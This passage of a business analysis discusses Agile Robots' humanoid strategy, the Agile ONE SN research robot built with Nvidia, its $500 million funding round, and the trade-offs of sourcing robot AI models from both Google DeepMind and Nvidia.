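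Most of these jobs do not require legs. Ciupek describes legs as a side issue in current practice and says the right choice of legs and hands depends on the application. Factory floors are usually flat, and a robot on a wide wheeled base is much less likely to fall when an emergency stop cuts its power. The base can also hold a heavier battery, which would help with battery life and weight distribution, two problems that Chen, in Stanciuc's article, still considers unsolved. Christa reports, however, that the company's robots do somersaults and dances for more than show, perhaps because these movements stress the motors and balance software.

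If wheels are enough for now, Agile Robots needs better grasping more urgently than the whole-body control DeepMind introduced in July. A wheeled humanoid with two arms is also closer to the two-armed robots DeepMind has done most of its work on.

The company is also considering "robots as a service", which would let a factory lease extra robots for a busy season. This could work only if the robots are quick and cheap to set up. At the integration costs estimated earlier, preparing a conventional cell might cost $120,000, or $2,000 a day over a lease of 60 working days, on top of the charge for the robot. A robot that learned the job from an afternoon of demonstrations would avoid much of this expense, although someone would still have to assess its safety at every new site.

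Leasing would also shift the risk of a poor success rate from the customer to the lessor, because the customer could return the robot, whereas a buyer would have a reason to keep improving it. Leased robots could be especially useful for the data loop, because each would work in several factories and record more varied data than a robot that stays in one place. However, every factory would have to agree to the recording and would want its images deleted before the robot moved on, perhaps to a competitor.

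### Nvidia and the Agile ONE SN

On 21 October, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, Agile Robots and Nvidia presented the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for researchers. It is 1.4 metres tall, 34 centimetres shorter than Agile ONE, and can lift 3 kilograms with each arm. It has 31 independent movements, not counting the fingers, and uses cameras on the head and wrists as well as a laser scanner. *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (Gasgoo, 2026) gives its weight as 43 kilograms, while *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026) gives 40. The hands may account for the difference.

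Those hands come from Wuji, a company in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots' Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026). Each has five fingers and 20 independent movements, senses touch and adjusts its force 1,000 times a second. The choice is surprising because Agile Robots' founders made their names with robot hands. Weight may be one reason, since the company's own Agile Hand weighs 1.5 kilograms, half of what the small robot's arm can lift. A second model, the Agile ONE S, uses the same body and is also for laboratories and developers, according to Dotson's *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation* (2026).

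Nvidia supplies the computer and most of the software. The computer, a Jetson Thor, sits inside the robot and runs the model that controls its movements, which avoids the delay of communicating with a distant data centre. The model, GR00T 1.7, is an open-source VLA model that developers can download and train further.

Chen calls the SN a "full-stack" humanoid with an "open reference design". In practice, a laboratory receives a robot, a model and a set of tools that already work together. It would use them roughly like this:

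1. A researcher records demonstrations on the robot.
2. Nvidia's software generates further examples from them.
3. The model trains on both sets and practises in a simulator, using a digital copy of the robot that comes with it.
4. The researcher evaluates the new version, installs it on the Jetson computer and tests it on the real robot.

According to Gasgoo, this cuts the time needed to set up a research project from weeks to days. Neither company has published a success rate for the SN on any task. A connection to Nvidia's Halos safety system is planned.

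The S and SN should be available in early 2027. Chen named Stanford University and ETH Zurich as potential customers. Even a large laboratory might buy only about ten, and at that rate Agile Robots would need 100 to 200 laboratories to sell its planned output for 2027. The company already knows many laboratories through Franka's arms.

Stanciuc writes that robots in universities can generate the real-world data needed to improve performance. As with Franka's arms, Agile Robots would need an agreement to use a university's recordings. The recordings would also show a small robot with another company's hands doing laboratory tasks. They could help Agile ONE learn, as recordings from other robots helped Apollo in DeepMind's tests, but they are a poor substitute for recordings from a customer's production line.

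Agile Robots is one of many robot makers in Nvidia's network. The update to Nvidia's Isaac platform, which includes the SN, is meant to bring more industrial robot makers onto a single set of software (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*). Nvidia was also working on humanoids with the Chinese company Unitree in June (Li, 2026, *Nvidia deepens humanoid robotics role with Unitree and Cosmos 3*). 杨 lists Universal Robots, a direct competitor of Agile Robots in cobots, among the users of GR00T. Agile Robots therefore shares Nvidia as a model supplier with competitors, as it does DeepMind.

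### The $500 million round

On 12 November Agile Robots announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion. SoftBank led the round, as it had in 2021. Nvidia, the Japanese industrial group Hitachi and the investment firm T.Capital also took part. The round was smaller than expected. In June, The Next Web's *SoftBank is reportedly in early talks to back an $800m Agile Robots round* had reported that the company might raise $800 million, including more than $300 million from SoftBank.

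The company plans to spend the money on expansion in the United States, new uses for its robots, more manufacturing capacity and entry into other markets. Some of the new capacity may be in Germany. The company did not say how much it would spend on each of these, or on AI models. Chen told the New York Times that the money also puts the company in a stronger position to consider a stock market listing, according to Stanciuc.

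If the planned US ban on Chinese-made robots also covered major components, the SN's Wuji hands might keep it out of laboratories such as Stanford's. Agile Robots could fit different hands, but researchers would then have to adapt their models.

The $8.5 billion valuation is about 25 times Sacra's estimate of Agile Robots' 2025 revenue. That multiple is hard to justify with robot arm sales and integration work alone, because their margins are modest. It makes more sense if investors expect humanoids to sell in large numbers or the software to become much more profitable than the hardware. Neura Robotics reached a similar valuation of roughly $7 billion in June.

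Agile Robots says it has raised a total of $2 billion. Sacra counted at most $380 million by April 2022, so the company must have raised about $1.1 billion between then and the latest round. Its workforce has also grown quickly, from more than 2,500 employees in March, according to the company, to more than 3,500 in November, according to dpa's report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Part of the increase probably came from the purchase of Krause Automation, which the March announcement did not yet list as a subsidiary.

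Neither dpa nor EconoTimes mentions DeepMind in its account of the company's plans. dpa describes an in-house control platform, which draws on real industrial data, as the technological centre of the business. These reports are only weak evidence that the DeepMind partnership has lost importance, since news of a funding round tends to focus on the investors. In July, DeepMind thanked Agile Robots for its support, and neither company has announced an end to the work. But Agile Robots' public plans feature DeepMind less than they did in March, and Nvidia much more.

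### Working with several model suppliers

Agile Robots now has three sources of models:

| | Google DeepMind | Nvidia | Agile Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini Robotics | GR00T | Its own foundation model |
| Access to the VLA model | Google's robotics partners | Open source | In-house |
| Machine | None named in the announcement; DeepMind has tested Franka arms | Agile ONE SN | Agile ONE |
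| First use | Industrial and manufacturing tasks | Research and development | Industrial work |
| Financial tie | None disclosed | Shareholder since November 2026 | |

The boundary between the two partnerships is not entirely clear in practice, although one starts in factories and the other in laboratories. Franka Robotics, whose arms DeepMind uses, also works with Nvidia's Isaac tools to control robots through spoken or written instructions, according to 杨. EconoTimes reports that research on the SN can feed into the company's industrial robot.

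Agile Robots has not explained how it will choose between the models, so the arguments below are inferences based on how such models work and who controls them.

Using several suppliers protects Agile Robots from decisions it cannot influence, such as the early shutdown of ER 1.6. A factory could store a copy of GR00T and keep using the tested version for years, even if Nvidia stopped supporting it. It has no such assurance with a model that Google controls. A second supplier also strengthens Agile Robots' position in negotiations with DeepMind over prices and data.

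Agile Robots can also compare the models on its own machines. If one model succeeded in 75% of attempts at a job and the other in 85%, about 250 attempts with each would usually be enough to tell them apart. At 30 seconds per attempt, that would take roughly two hours per model. Agile Robots would learn more about its own arms from this test than from any result from Apollo 2. Hyundai also works with both suppliers, so the arrangement is not unusual.

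Dividing a fleet between GR00T and Gemini Robotics would mainly weaken the data loop that Agile Robots and DeepMind announced in March, because each model would get fewer useful corrections than if the whole fleet ran on it. Ordinary demonstrations can train any model, since they consist of images, positions and movements, but recordings of failures are harder to share. If GR00T tends to grip a bracket too far to the left, for example, the corrections show how to recover from a mistake that Gemini Robotics may never make.

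Another obstacle is that a customer that lets Agile Robots send its recordings to DeepMind has not, by doing so, agreed to share them with Nvidia. Engineers would also have to connect, test and assess each model separately, and repeat some of that work with every new version. Nvidia's stake might lead Agile Robots to favour GR00T, but Nvidia cannot dictate the choice of model, because all the investors in the November round together bought only about 6% of Agile Robots.

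Working with more than one model supplier looks sensible for Agile Robots at this stage. The company has not shown that even one customer's site is recording varied work for DeepMind. If thousands of its robots were already doing so, dividing the data would be a major drawback, but for now it has more to gain from finding out which model works best on its arms. To keep that choice open, it needs customer contracts that let it use recordings with more than one supplier, and an agreement with DeepMind that does not reserve them for Gemini.
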